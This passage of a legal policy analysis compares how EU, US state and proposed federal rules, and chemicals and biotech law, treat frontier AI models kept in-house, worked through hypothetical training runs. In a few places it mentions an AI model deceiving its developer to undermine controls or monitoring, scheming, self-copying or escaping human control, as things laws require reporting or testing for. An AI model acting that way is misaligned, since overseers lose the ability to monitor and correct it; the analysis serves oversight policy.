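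His last argument is that the opposite view would lead to stricter rules for less capable technology. If the Act excluded in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still cover in-house systems built on narrower models.

Article 2(6) gives some further support, without relying on a recital, for the view that putting a model into service can bring it under the Act. It exempts "AI systems or AI models" that a developer puts into service only for science, and models wouldn't need that exemption if putting them into service could never bring them under the Act. The drafters may have used "put into service" loosely, though, since their definition of the term mentions only systems.

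In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) also conclude that Recital 97 would bring most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies under the Act. They give the same examples of exempt scientific research as Apollo's summary, so their reading is probably not independent.

### The case against

Article 2(1) supports the opposite view. It applies the Act to companies that put *systems* into service, but mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. The lawmakers could have covered in-house use of models by adding three words. Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a model without a system, so an exemption for models alone would cover very few cases.

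A weakness of the reply is that it depends on Recital 97. He rejects the looser wording of Recital 109 because a recital can't override an article. A company could likewise object that software never released outside the company isn't on any market in the ordinary sense, and that a recital can't change this. He could answer that Recital 97 only clarifies an unclear term, which EU courts allow recitals to do. Whether a court would agree probably depends on how unclear it finds "placing on the market".

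The "purely internal processes" sentence is a more serious difficulty, because it comes from the same recital and seems to describe in-house use exactly. Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. He also cites the Commission's guidelines as treating a model "used for internal processes" as placed on the market, but he omits a condition. As the law firm Freshfields reports the guidelines' example, the processes must be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or must affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines therefore support covering only some in-house uses.

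A bank that uses its own model to decide who gets loans would clearly meet the condition, since the decisions affect people's rights. A company that uses its model to summarise its own meetings probably would not. Using a model to write software at an AI company is somewhere in between. If the model writes much of the code in the company's products, it is hard to call the process inessential. But the Act doesn't define "essential", and the company might answer that its engineers could write the code themselves, only more slowly.

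For models above 10^25 FLOP, the company also has to deal with Recital 97's statement that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This seems to override the research exclusion, which makes sense as policy because some risks of a very capable model don't depend on having customers. A company could still argue that the statement is circular, because only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk, and the research exclusion removes its model from the definition of a general-purpose model. That argument works for a laboratory prototype but is weaker once staff use the model for ordinary work, because research is then no longer its sole purpose.

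The company could also argue that a model with no outside users poses no systemic risk as defined, because the risk must be one that can spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it and their users, and such a model has no value chain. But the definition covers risks that *can* spread this way, and a company that uses an in-house model to train its next product may pass faults on to everyone who uses that product.

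A company might also claim the scientific exemption in Article 2(6), especially if its staff use the model to do AI research. Pistillo replies that most such research is product-oriented. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work to develop a product or scale up its manufacture. By analogy, he would exempt models that researchers train to study how deception arises or what the parts of a network do, but not work on training methods for the next commercial model or on using the company's chips more efficiently.

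He admits the analogy is imperfect. Scientific projects can be enormous, as the particle collider at CERN shows, and the EU's data protection law defines scientific research without a limit on size. A purpose test also has a problem, because a discovery about how networks learn may be pure science at first and part of a product within three months.

The whole case for coverage depends on geography, because own use and market placement must each be "in the Union". Pistillo notes that it is unclear what either requirement means for software that runs on a server in one country while people use it from another.

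Companies had asked for clarity on several of these points. In April 2025, four months before the duties began, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* listed the limits of the research exemption among the main sources of uncertainty. The Commission's guidelines followed in July, and Clifford Chance judged their treatment of market placement useful but insufficient. When Pistillo wrote in May 2026, it was still unclear whether in-house use triggers the Act, which work before deployment is exempt, and where science ends and product development begins. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding answer, but the Commission can enforce its own interpretation in the meantime and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

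### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice accept more specific duties, some of which begin before release. Pistillo describes the safety chapter as requiring signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including its development before it is placed on the market. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a company is most likely to use that ability in-house.

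According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must repeat their evaluations after changes to such things as the training compute, the compute the model uses when it runs, and the tools it can access. Signatories must also report serious incidents at any point in the lifecycle. If someone broke into the company and stole Run C's parameters, the company should report it to the AI Office even if it had never sold the model.

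The company makes most of the judgements itself. It sets its own risk levels and decides which risks are acceptable, so it could treat an in-house model as safer than a public one and apply weaker precautions. It also decides whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety assessment. A model that gains a new tool every week may change a lot over three months without any single change seeming important.

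The most detailed document is the Code's Model Report, which signatories must submit when they place a model on the market. Besides evaluation results, it must cover how they have used the model so far, including any use to develop or test other models, and how they plan to develop it over the next six months. The AI Office can therefore learn about months of in-house use, but only when the company is about to release the model.

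Kwon and Casper conclude that when a company keeps a model in-house, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level, and any incident reports. The AI Office can request more, but only if it knows the model exists.

This conclusion doesn't fit well with their own reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an in-house system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe a Model Report for that model too. For Run C, the report would be due in May, before the Dublin engineers got access. If in-house use doesn't count, no report is due, but the company may then have no duties at all, because the Code applies only to models already within the Act. Whether the Act applies and how much the AI Office sees therefore both depend on the same disputed question.

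### The rules applied to Runs A, B and C

The table assumes that the company trains its models in the United States and has some staff in the EU.

| Run | Notice to the Commission | Duties to document the model and manage its risks | Clear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: 10^24 FLOP, an experiment | None; the run is below 10^25 | None; research before market placement | Clear |
| Run B: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a shelved prototype | Probably none if the company never meant to release the model; probably due if it did | None; nobody used the model for real work | Notice disputed, the rest clear |
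| Run C: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, six months of staff use | Probably due once EU staff use the model, and possibly before training | Probably yes for work essential to a product; less certain for other work | Disputed |

The exemption matters more for Run A than you would expect from the run's size. Run A is above the 10^23 figure, so without the exemption the company might have to document every experiment of this kind.

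For run B, timing matters as well as intention. The run takes about nine days. If the company makes its estimate on the first day and wants to release the model, the deadline for the notice falls about five days after training ends. By then the researchers may have measured the prototype, found it disappointing and shelved it. The guidelines call for notice without delay, so waiting until the last day would be risky, but a company that waited could say that it no longer planned to release the model. The exemption would not help if the company later trained a product from the same parameters, because the prototype and the product would be the same model. The notice would be due as soon as the company knew that it was going to release a model of that size.

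Run C has no single answer, because the result depends on where the staff are and what they do:

- If only staff in California use the model and none of its output reaches the EU, the Act almost certainly doesn't apply.
- If engineers in Dublin use it to write code for products that the company sells, the case for coverage is at its strongest, because the guidelines' own example of market placement fits.
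- If the Dublin office uses it only to summarise meetings, the company can rely on the "purely internal processes" sentence. The Commission can respond with the sentence on systemic risk, and it is hard to predict which would prevail.
- If the Dublin office uses it for AI safety research, the company still can't easily claim the scientific exemption, because it didn't build the model solely for that purpose.

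On balance, the text of the Act supports applying it to a model of this size when EU staff rely on the model for product work, but a company could reasonably argue that it doesn't apply. A company that wanted to avoid the dispute could deny its European staff access to the model, and keep the model's output out of Europe, until release.

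## How do United States rules treat models that never leave the company?

A company that keeps an in-house model out of Europe may still have to report on it in the United States. California already requires large developers to tell the state about risks from internal use, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. All three states leave most of the judgements to the developer and keep its summaries confidential. The government would have learned more about such models under an earlier federal scheme, because reporting started with the training run.

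### Reports tied to training

Executive Order 14110 called for reports on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks threatening security or public health, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have put this reporting on a regular schedule (Federal Register, 2024).

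A company would have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or the acquisition of a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast links between its machines. The invented cluster behind Runs A, B and C has 100,000 chips of 10^15 operations per second each, which puts it exactly at the speed limit, so one more chip would make it reportable. Since such a cluster needs about a month to reach the training threshold, the cluster test covered companies that could carry out a reportable run, whether or not they did.

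The rule applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone else in the country. Its definition of a company could include universities and research centres, and it had no revenue test or research exemption. Even so, the bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

Each company would have emailed the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing the runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the executive order's topics (training plans, the security of the parameters, and the results of safety tests), as well as who owned the parameters and anything else relevant to the model's reliability or to national security.

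The bureau was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help non-state actors make biological weapons. A company with no further large runs would still have had to confirm that to the bureau every quarter for seven quarters, or nearly two years.

When the government learned of Run C would have depended on when the company decided to train it. If the company had decided by 15 January, it would have listed the run in that day's notice, six weeks before training began on 1 March. If it had decided in February, its first notice of the run would have been due on 15 April, when training was more than three-quarters done. A company could have planned, started and finished a 58-day run between two notices, although few companies would commit $280 million of chip time with so little planning.

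The rule also didn't specify whether a company should add up the operations used in different stages of one model's training. It applied the threshold to a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for later stages could have argued that neither run was over the threshold. California's law counts pre-training and later stages together.

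The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may have been too low, but the burden is small compared with the cost of a training run above 10^26 operations.

The scheme's legal basis explains why it applied whether or not a model was released. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about industries that national defence depends on. The bureau said military suppliers would want to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing them, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could tamper with them. Those answers don't depend on whether a model is on sale. The same Act would have kept the reports confidential.

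The bureau had already collected this information once, through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule would have made this reporting permanent. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in a copy from mid-November 2024. Two months later President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule was meant to carry out. But the power to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could probably revive the scheme without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of that Act in force.

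### What California took out of public view

California requires a company to publish a report on a model only when it releases the model. For a model that stays in-house, the law relies on the company's published safety framework, confidential risk summaries, incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns.

An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the session ended, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and instead required developers to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100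 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the summaries confidential, since a public assessment of an unreleased model could help competitors learn what the company was about to sell and thieves learn what was worth stealing. But confidentiality limits outside scrutiny more than it would for a released model. If a company publishes a poor assessment of a released model, researchers can test the model themselves and report the problems. Nobody outside the company can test Run C, and only a few state officials will read what the company wrote about it.

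### The framework and the word "extensively"

A large developer's published framework must cover all its frontier models, including those it never releases. Three of the required topics directly concern in-house models. The company must explain how it protects unreleased parameters from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff. It must also explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. Finally, it must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

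The framework is binding, and METR points out that a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the company behind Run C has promised to test every model before staff use it, it must test the model from Run C. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change a promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

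The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it leaves unclear whether the word refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. Suppose twenty researchers try out the model from Run C for a week, and two thousand engineers then write code with it for six months. The engineers' use is surely extensive and the researchers' probably isn't, but if the company added one team at a time, no particular day would clearly call for a review.

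Kwon and Casper treat this as uncertainty about when the law covers internal use at all, which seems too strong. The requirement that use be extensive applies to the duty to describe a review in the framework. The separate duty to send summaries to the state covers "internal use" without qualification. A company that thinks its use isn't extensive may put off the review, but it can't use that argument to withhold a summary of an assessment it has made.

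### Summaries that few people see

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer may choose another reasonable schedule without the office's agreement if it informs the office in writing.

The duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a company that uses three models in-house and has assessed one of them has one assessment to summarise. The framework should limit this problem, because the company must state in it how it assesses the risks of internal use, and then do what it said. But the law sets no standard for how often or how thoroughly the company must assess those risks.

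Kwon and Casper object that the state receives only summaries, without the underlying test data, methods or logs, and cannot independently check them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This discourages a company from lying to the office, but it does much less about a weak assessment that the company reports honestly.

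Kwon and Casper add that small changes to an in-house model can add up unnoticed between summaries, as they can under the EU's Code of Practice. A released model changes in more visible steps because customers need each version to stay the same for a while.

Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymous, aggregated report on the safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must report similarly on disclosures by employees. Neither report has to mention the internal-use summaries, so legislators could read both without learning how many summaries arrived in the law's first year or whether any worried the officials who read them.

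The office must review every incident report from a developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the law includes no matching duty to review the summaries. The office may read them, but the law doesn't require it to reply, ask questions or take any other action.

### Incidents and employees

California defines critical safety incidents narrowly for models that stay in-house, limiting several categories to events that cause harm. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole the parameters of Run C and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would not have to tell the state. According to METR, a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft.

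One category of reportable incident doesn't require an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to undermine its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. This could easily involve an in-house model, because the developer is the one being deceived, but the developer can only report deception it notices.

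Only the company's managers and other employees are likely to know whether a summary leaves something out. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger and report it to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their reports. An earlier draft protected contractors, but the final law does not. It also doesn't cover an engineer who only uses the model to write code, although METR notes that any employee in California may safely report a breach of the law itself.

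Illinois's law goes a little further by also protecting employees who disclose a violation in good faith. It does not specify whom they may tell, and METR thinks the protection might cover disclosure to the press. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's Act.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York copied most of California's provisions on internal use, including the confidential summaries and the undefined term "extensively". Its main addition for unreleased models is that a large developer must register by filing a disclosure statement, even if it has no plans to release a model.

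Kwon and Casper see registration as a partial answer to a circular problem. A regulator can demand information only from companies that the law covers, but it may need that information to identify them. California has no register, so it depends on developers coming forward or on officials finding them by other means. New York's register will identify the companies but won't list what they have in-house, so officials will still have to think to ask about Run C.

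Illinois has a similar filing duty and, from 2028, requires yearly independent audits of the kind that California dropped. METR describes the two laws as otherwise similar, which suggests that Illinois frameworks deal with internal use as California's do. If so, an auditor could ask to see the risk review for Run C and find out whether anyone had done one. The developer must give the auditor access to whatever the auditor reasonably needs, but may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies.

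This would be the first time any of the three laws let an outsider compare what a company promised about an in-house model with what it did. Because the audit covers only procedure, a company could pass by following an undemanding framework.

### The state laws applied to Runs A, B and C

The table applies in 2028, when all the provisions will be in effect, to a company that counts as large and trains and uses its models partly in each of the three states.

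| Run | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: 10^24 FLOP, an experiment | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Run B: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a shelved prototype | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Run C: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while training | Published framework; no notice of the run | Published framework and a disclosure statement; no notice of the run | As in New York |
| Run C: six months of staff use | About two confidential summaries | About two confidential summaries | About two confidential summaries, and the yearly audit of procedures |

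Runs A and B are too small to fall under the state laws, so their research purpose makes no difference. A company that has also trained Run C is a frontier developer, but this doesn't make its smaller models frontier models. Run B's model would fall under the laws only if the company trained it further, with more than 7 × 10^25 additional operations.

Suppose instead that the company had measured the model from Run C for a week and shelved it. California has no general exemption for research, but the result would be much the same as if it had one. The company would not have to publish a report. Because staff hardly use the model, there may also be no internal-use assessment to summarise, and it is unclear whether a week of measurement counts as internal use. The company would still have to protect the parameters as its framework promises, but it could keep a prototype of 2 × 10^26 operations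 on its servers for years without the state knowing.

Executive Order 14110 would have treated the shelved version of Run C the same as the version that staff used. It would not have required reports on Runs A and B either, but the government would at least have learned from a report on a slightly larger cluster that the company could carry out such runs.

### A federal duty without a penalty for in-house models

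The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 29 September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme and give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model parameters on request. Kwon and Casper describe it as covering anyone who develops such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The evaluations would test for dangers that could arise before release, such as a model scheming against its developer or escaping human control.

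That is far more than any state receives. For Run C, officials could examine the model directly instead of relying on the company's two summaries.

The bill would be hard to enforce against models kept in-house. It forbids a company from deploying a system unless the company has complied, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper read this to mean that a company that ignored the programme and kept its model in-house would break the law but face no effective sanction. The department also can't request parameters from a company it doesn't know is covered. They conclude that a company could run a very capable internal system for years, and that the government might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

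The ban on deployment would still have some effect on companies with products to sell, because a company that hid a model would have to comply before releasing it. It would have the least effect on a company that had decided to keep its best model for itself.

### The FRONTIER Act and internal use

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, adopts much of California's approach and tightens several provisions on internal use. Developers would have to review risks before deciding whether to use a model internally, and the bill omits the word "extensively". They would send summaries every three months unless a federal official agreed to another schedule, and the official would have to review each summary. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

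For the largest developers, the licensed outside verifier's work would explicitly cover risks from internal use. The verifier would have access to people, records and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. This goes further than the Illinois audit because the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, as well as whether the company had followed them.

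The bill is weaker on timing. A large developer would not need a framework, an audit or a registration until one year after the bill becomes law or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If Run C, which takes 58 days to train, made a company qualify, the company could finish training and give the model to its staff a month before these duties began. For companies that already qualify, the delay would end one year after the bill becomes law.

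The bill's definitions cover only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Congress often uses such phrases to show that it has the constitutional power to legislate, and a court would probably read this one broadly. But if a company shelved a prototype, it could argue that the law didn't apply because the company had neither supplied the model to anyone nor used it in commerce. Other parts of the bill count against this argument, because they refer to developing a frontier model separately from deploying or operating one.

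The ban on false statements is also narrower than California's. It covers the reports that developers publish at release but not the confidential summaries. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use over an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law grants a comparable power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

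An order can restrict some uses of a model while allowing others. For instance, the Secretary could let researchers study Run C but forbid the company to let it change code on live systems. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later versions made by altering the model's parameters, so the company couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning the model further.

It is hard to predict how often the Secretary could use this power. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the required scale, and an imminent one as a risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, the definition might cover a risk that exists today even if the disaster was years away. A company would no doubt argue at the hearing that "imminent" must mean more than that.

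The Secretary would also need to know about the danger. A verifier that found an imminent risk at one of the largest developers would have 72 hours to refer the matter. A smaller developer that still counted as large would have no verifier, so the warning would probably come from the company's own summaries or incident reports. The emergency power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Secretary could therefore order a laboratory that had trained Run C with investors' money and earned nothing to stop using the model. But the laboratory would owe no summaries, so the Secretary might have no reason to suspect that the model existed.

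## Why do laws exempt research, and how do other fields limit the exemption?

A law on toys or toasters protects the people who come into contact with the product, so the maker's duties begin when it supplies the product to someone. AI laws adopted much of this approach. Kwon and Casper list the assumptions that came with it: development and deployment happen at different times, the risks come from outside use, and duties should begin when the product enters the market. These assumptions hold for most research, and there are several other good reasons to exempt experiments.

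### The case for an exemption

The case for the exemption is strongest for runs like Run A, the seven-hour experiment at 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model stays on the company's servers, and nobody outside the company uses it. If the company later sells a product based on the model, the duties start then, so customers lose no protection from the delay.

Plans at this scale also change constantly. A team that does three such runs a day chooses each one after seeing the results of the last, so a notice sent on Monday might describe work the team had dropped by Wednesday. Many experiments fail, so even accurate notices would often describe models that the team had discarded.

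Research also has legal protection. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and it isn't limited to universities. Recital 25 of the AI Act cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the Act's research exemptions. Besides adding paperwork, reporting experiments in advance can let an authority discourage the ones it dislikes, and scientists who expect awkward questions may drop a project before anyone asks. Safety researchers are especially exposed because they sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive in order to study it, and an official could easily misread a report of that.

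Reports can also leak, and what a laboratory tries next reveals where it expects progress. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes even a model's total training compute as potentially "highly sensitive information".

Finally, reporting has a fixed cost, which is hard on small teams. Suppose one notice takes 40 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $6,000. A university experiment of 10^22 FLOP needs about $14,000 of chip time, so the notice would add 43% to that cost. A company that did Run A a hundred times a month would spend 4,000 hours a month on notices, the work of 25 full-time employees. Officials would have to read all of them and would struggle to find the few that mattered.

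### The same reasons above 10^26 FLOP

The cost argument almost disappears at this size. The same $6,000 is about 0.004% of the $140 million in chip time for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Even a report that took a hundred times as much work would add less than half a percent. A team can have few members and still do such a run if investors pay for it, but a team that can buy $140 million of computing can afford to fill in a form. (Heavier duties, such as an annual audit, could still strain a company with thirty employees.)

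The industry submission acknowledges that developers will have to track training compute for other duties under the AI Act, such as working out energy consumption. Its complaints are that there is no standard way to measure compute, and that it is technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the portions of a synthetic dataset that end up in training. These difficulties are real, but they concern which operations to count, and a developer faces them whether the model is a prototype or a product.

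Regulators are also much less likely to be overwhelmed by reports. The 100,000-chip cluster behind Run A could repeat that run more than 1,200 times a year, but could complete at most about twelve runs of 10^26 operations. The US Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds. If each had one such cluster and used it only for runs of 10^26 operations, they would send about 180 notices a year. A cluster ten times the size could do ten times as many runs, so the load on regulators could become a somewhat stronger argument for an exemption if clusters grow while the threshold stays fixed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, addresses part of the problem by making large developers share the cost of running the scheme. That pays for staff, but it doesn't guarantee that the state can find people who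 understand the reports.

The argument from product law is harder to judge. A large model on a private server reaches no more outsiders than a small one. If thieves copy the large model, or the company connects it to live systems, it could do more harm than a small one, but how much more depends on what it can do.

Freedom of science has no size limit either, so a scientist with 100,000 chips has the same right under Article 13 as one with ten. But Article 52 of the Charter allows a law to limit a right if the limit leaves the essence of the right intact and is necessary and proportionate to a public aim. A short confidential notice about a dozen runs a year would pass that test much more easily than a licence or a notice for every experiment. The fear of political interference is harder to answer, because a government is likely to take more interest in the largest models. The FRONTIER Act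 would let a US official suspend the development of a model, so a scientist could reasonably suspect that a duty to notify will lead to a duty to ask permission.

Secrecy becomes a stronger argument for the exemption as runs grow. A rival learns almost nothing from hearing that a company has done another Run A, but if it hears that Run C has started, it knows the company has committed $280 million to one model and roughly when a product might follow.

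The usual reply is to keep the reports confidential. New York, like California, already does this for summaries of internal-use risks. It also lets developers redact trade secrets from documents they must publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The submission said compute figures were sensitive to explain why companies that modify someone else's model might not know them. It assumed that the EU's AI Office would know them.

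Kwon and Casper also consider trade secrets a legitimate concern, but one that other industries have managed. Inspectors at American nuclear plants, for instance, work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper concede that the equivalent for AI would need secure facilities and expert staff, which are hard to put in place.

A confidentiality rule doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a list of every large unreleased model in the country, and such a list would be valuable. A theft would do less damage if each notice gave only the size and date of a run.

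The argument from uncertain plans holds only partly. The company behind Run C can estimate the run's size in advance, but it may not know whether it will sell the model, use it in-house or shelve it, because that depends on the results. A developer can therefore report a run's size early, but often not its purpose.

### Purpose, actor or effect

The EU defines its research exemption mainly by purpose. This closely follows the reasons for exempting research, but it is awkward when one activity has two purposes. Kwon and Casper point out that a system that speeds up the development of its successor is both a research project and a working tool. The law burdens real experiments if it exempts too little, but companies can relabel ordinary work as research if it exempts too much.

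New York bases its exemption on who does the research. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that legislators first passed did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version replaced much of the bill's text with California's but kept several of the original provisions.

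The academic exemption is among the provisions that remain, but the only colleges and universities it now covers are those in New York State. It now also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York institutions share computing power, whether or not the work is academic research.

Gluck notes that California has no such exemption. A private Californian university with more than $500 million in revenue would be a large frontier developer if it trained Run C, while a similar university in New York would have no obligations under that state's law. Few universities could pay for such a run, so the difference currently has little practical effect. An actor test is easy to apply because officials can check whether a college is accredited, but its weakness is that a model's abilities don't depend on who trained it.

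Partnerships between universities and companies make the test harder to apply. Under the 2025 version, a recipient of all of a developer's intellectual property rights in a model took over the duties of a large developer. The amended definitions omit this rule and cover only those who train models, so a company that bought a finished model from a university could argue that it had no duties until it trained the model further.

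The 2025 version also had a narrower exemption, based on purpose. It counted *using* a frontier model as deploying it, except for purposes such as training, development and evaluation. Under that wording, the company behind Run C would have needed a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before its staff used the model for ordinary work. The amended Act counts only giving third parties access as deployment. The earlier version's $100 million spending test also excluded experiments, because it counted only the cost of final training runs.

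A third approach makes the exemption depend on how the research affects people. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, takes this approach in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 3 exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption applies if researchers test Run B's model on mathematics problems. It probably wouldn't cover the same team if, for the same scientific purpose, they had the model argue politics with unsuspecting strangers to see whether it changed their votes.

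The exemption is also partly provisional. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty, a system that comes out of exempt research and is later made available for use should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design and development. A developer that expects to release a model therefore has a reason to keep good records from the start. The phrase "made available for use" doesn't specify to whom, so giving a model to a company's own staff might end the exemption.

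The convention would not by itself lead to a report on Run C, because it binds governments, which can choose how to deal with private companies, including through voluntary measures. An effect test also requires someone, usually the researcher, to judge the possible effects before the experiment starts.

### How chemicals law limits research

None of these three approaches limits the amount of research. Some older laws do, and others require notice or permission once the risk is high enough.

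| Law | Research that needs no notice | Research or production that does |
|---|---|---|
| REACH, the EU chemicals regulation | Experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year | Product and process research above the registration threshold: notice to the European Chemicals Agency, normally two weeks ahead, for a five-year exemption from registration |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act | Quantities no greater than reasonably necessary for research | Ordinary manufacture of a new chemical: notice 90 days ahead |
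| EU directive on contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms | Further work of negligible risk on premises already notified | Low-risk work: notice. Moderate-risk and high-risk work: written consent |
| US drug law | Laboratory and animal tests | Human trials of a new drug: an application, normally 30 days ahead |

REACH exempts scientific experiments only if they are small and take place under controlled conditions. Companies don't have to register a substance below one tonne a year anyway, so the exemption matters most for dangerous substances that would otherwise need authorisation or face restrictions.

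Once a company moves on to pilot plants and production trials, it can use the five-year exemption. It must submit a notice that identifies the substance, estimates the quantity and lists any customers taking part. The agency can set conditions, such as keeping the substance away from the public and collecting what is left at the end. It can also extend the exemption if the research programme justifies an extension.

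A similar rule for AI would require no notice for Run A, but it would require one for Run C and set a date when the exemption expires. Five years would be far too long for AI models because developers often replace them within months. The AI Act's research exemption has neither a size limit nor an end date.

REACH also replaces registration, which can require expensive safety data, with a simpler research notice. The precedent therefore supports requiring a short notice for large research runs more than it supports applying all the duties for released models to them.

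American chemicals law exempts "small quantities" used for research but sets no numerical limit. The Environmental Protection Agency defines a small quantity as whatever the research reasonably needs, and the research may include developing a product. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn those involved about health risks it has reason to suspect, but it doesn't have to notify the agency. Under a similar rule for training compute, a company could claim that its experiment reasonably needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

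The comparison with chemicals is seriously flawed because training compute is a cruder measure of danger than mass. Each gram of a given poison is equally toxic, so a tonne can harm many more people than a kilogram. Mass is still a crude measure, since REACH uses the same one-tonne limit for mild and potent substances. Training compute measures what went into making a model rather than what it can do, and ten times the compute might add a dangerous ability or none.

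A closer equivalent to mass may be the total computation a company uses to run the model. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on this cumulative inference compute as one possible trigger for duties. They think it would be harder to evade than a test based on the model's purpose and would limit exposure before the company complied, but they accept that it might not correspond to risk. Also, unlike a chemical in a factory, a model is not used up. A shelved prototype remains complete until someone deletes it, and a copy is as capable as the original.

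### Permission for risky research

EU law on modified micro-organisms doesn't exempt work just because it is research. A laboratory must notify the authority before it first uses its premises for work with these organisms, then classify each project into one of four risk classes. After that first notice, it only has to keep a record of its risk assessment for projects in the lowest class. For the top two classes, it must wait for written consent, which can take up to 90 days. If the class is in doubt, the stricter precautions apply until there is enough evidence to relax them.

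The history of this law is relevant to AI because the EU tried a test based on purpose and volume, then stopped using it for organisms that can multiply by themselves. The original 1990 directive had a separate category for small-scale research and other non-commercial work, and gave ten litres of culture as an example of small scale. In 1998 the EU replaced that division with the four risk classes.

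Biologists have an advantage over AI developers because they usually know the parent organism and the gene they are adding. A developer can forecast a model's abilities from earlier models but can't test them before training. If the rule on doubtful cases applied to AI, almost every record-breaking run would start in a strict class, and the wait for consent could be longer than Run C's 58 days of training. Compute would still be useful for assigning a provisional class, which test results could then raise or lower.

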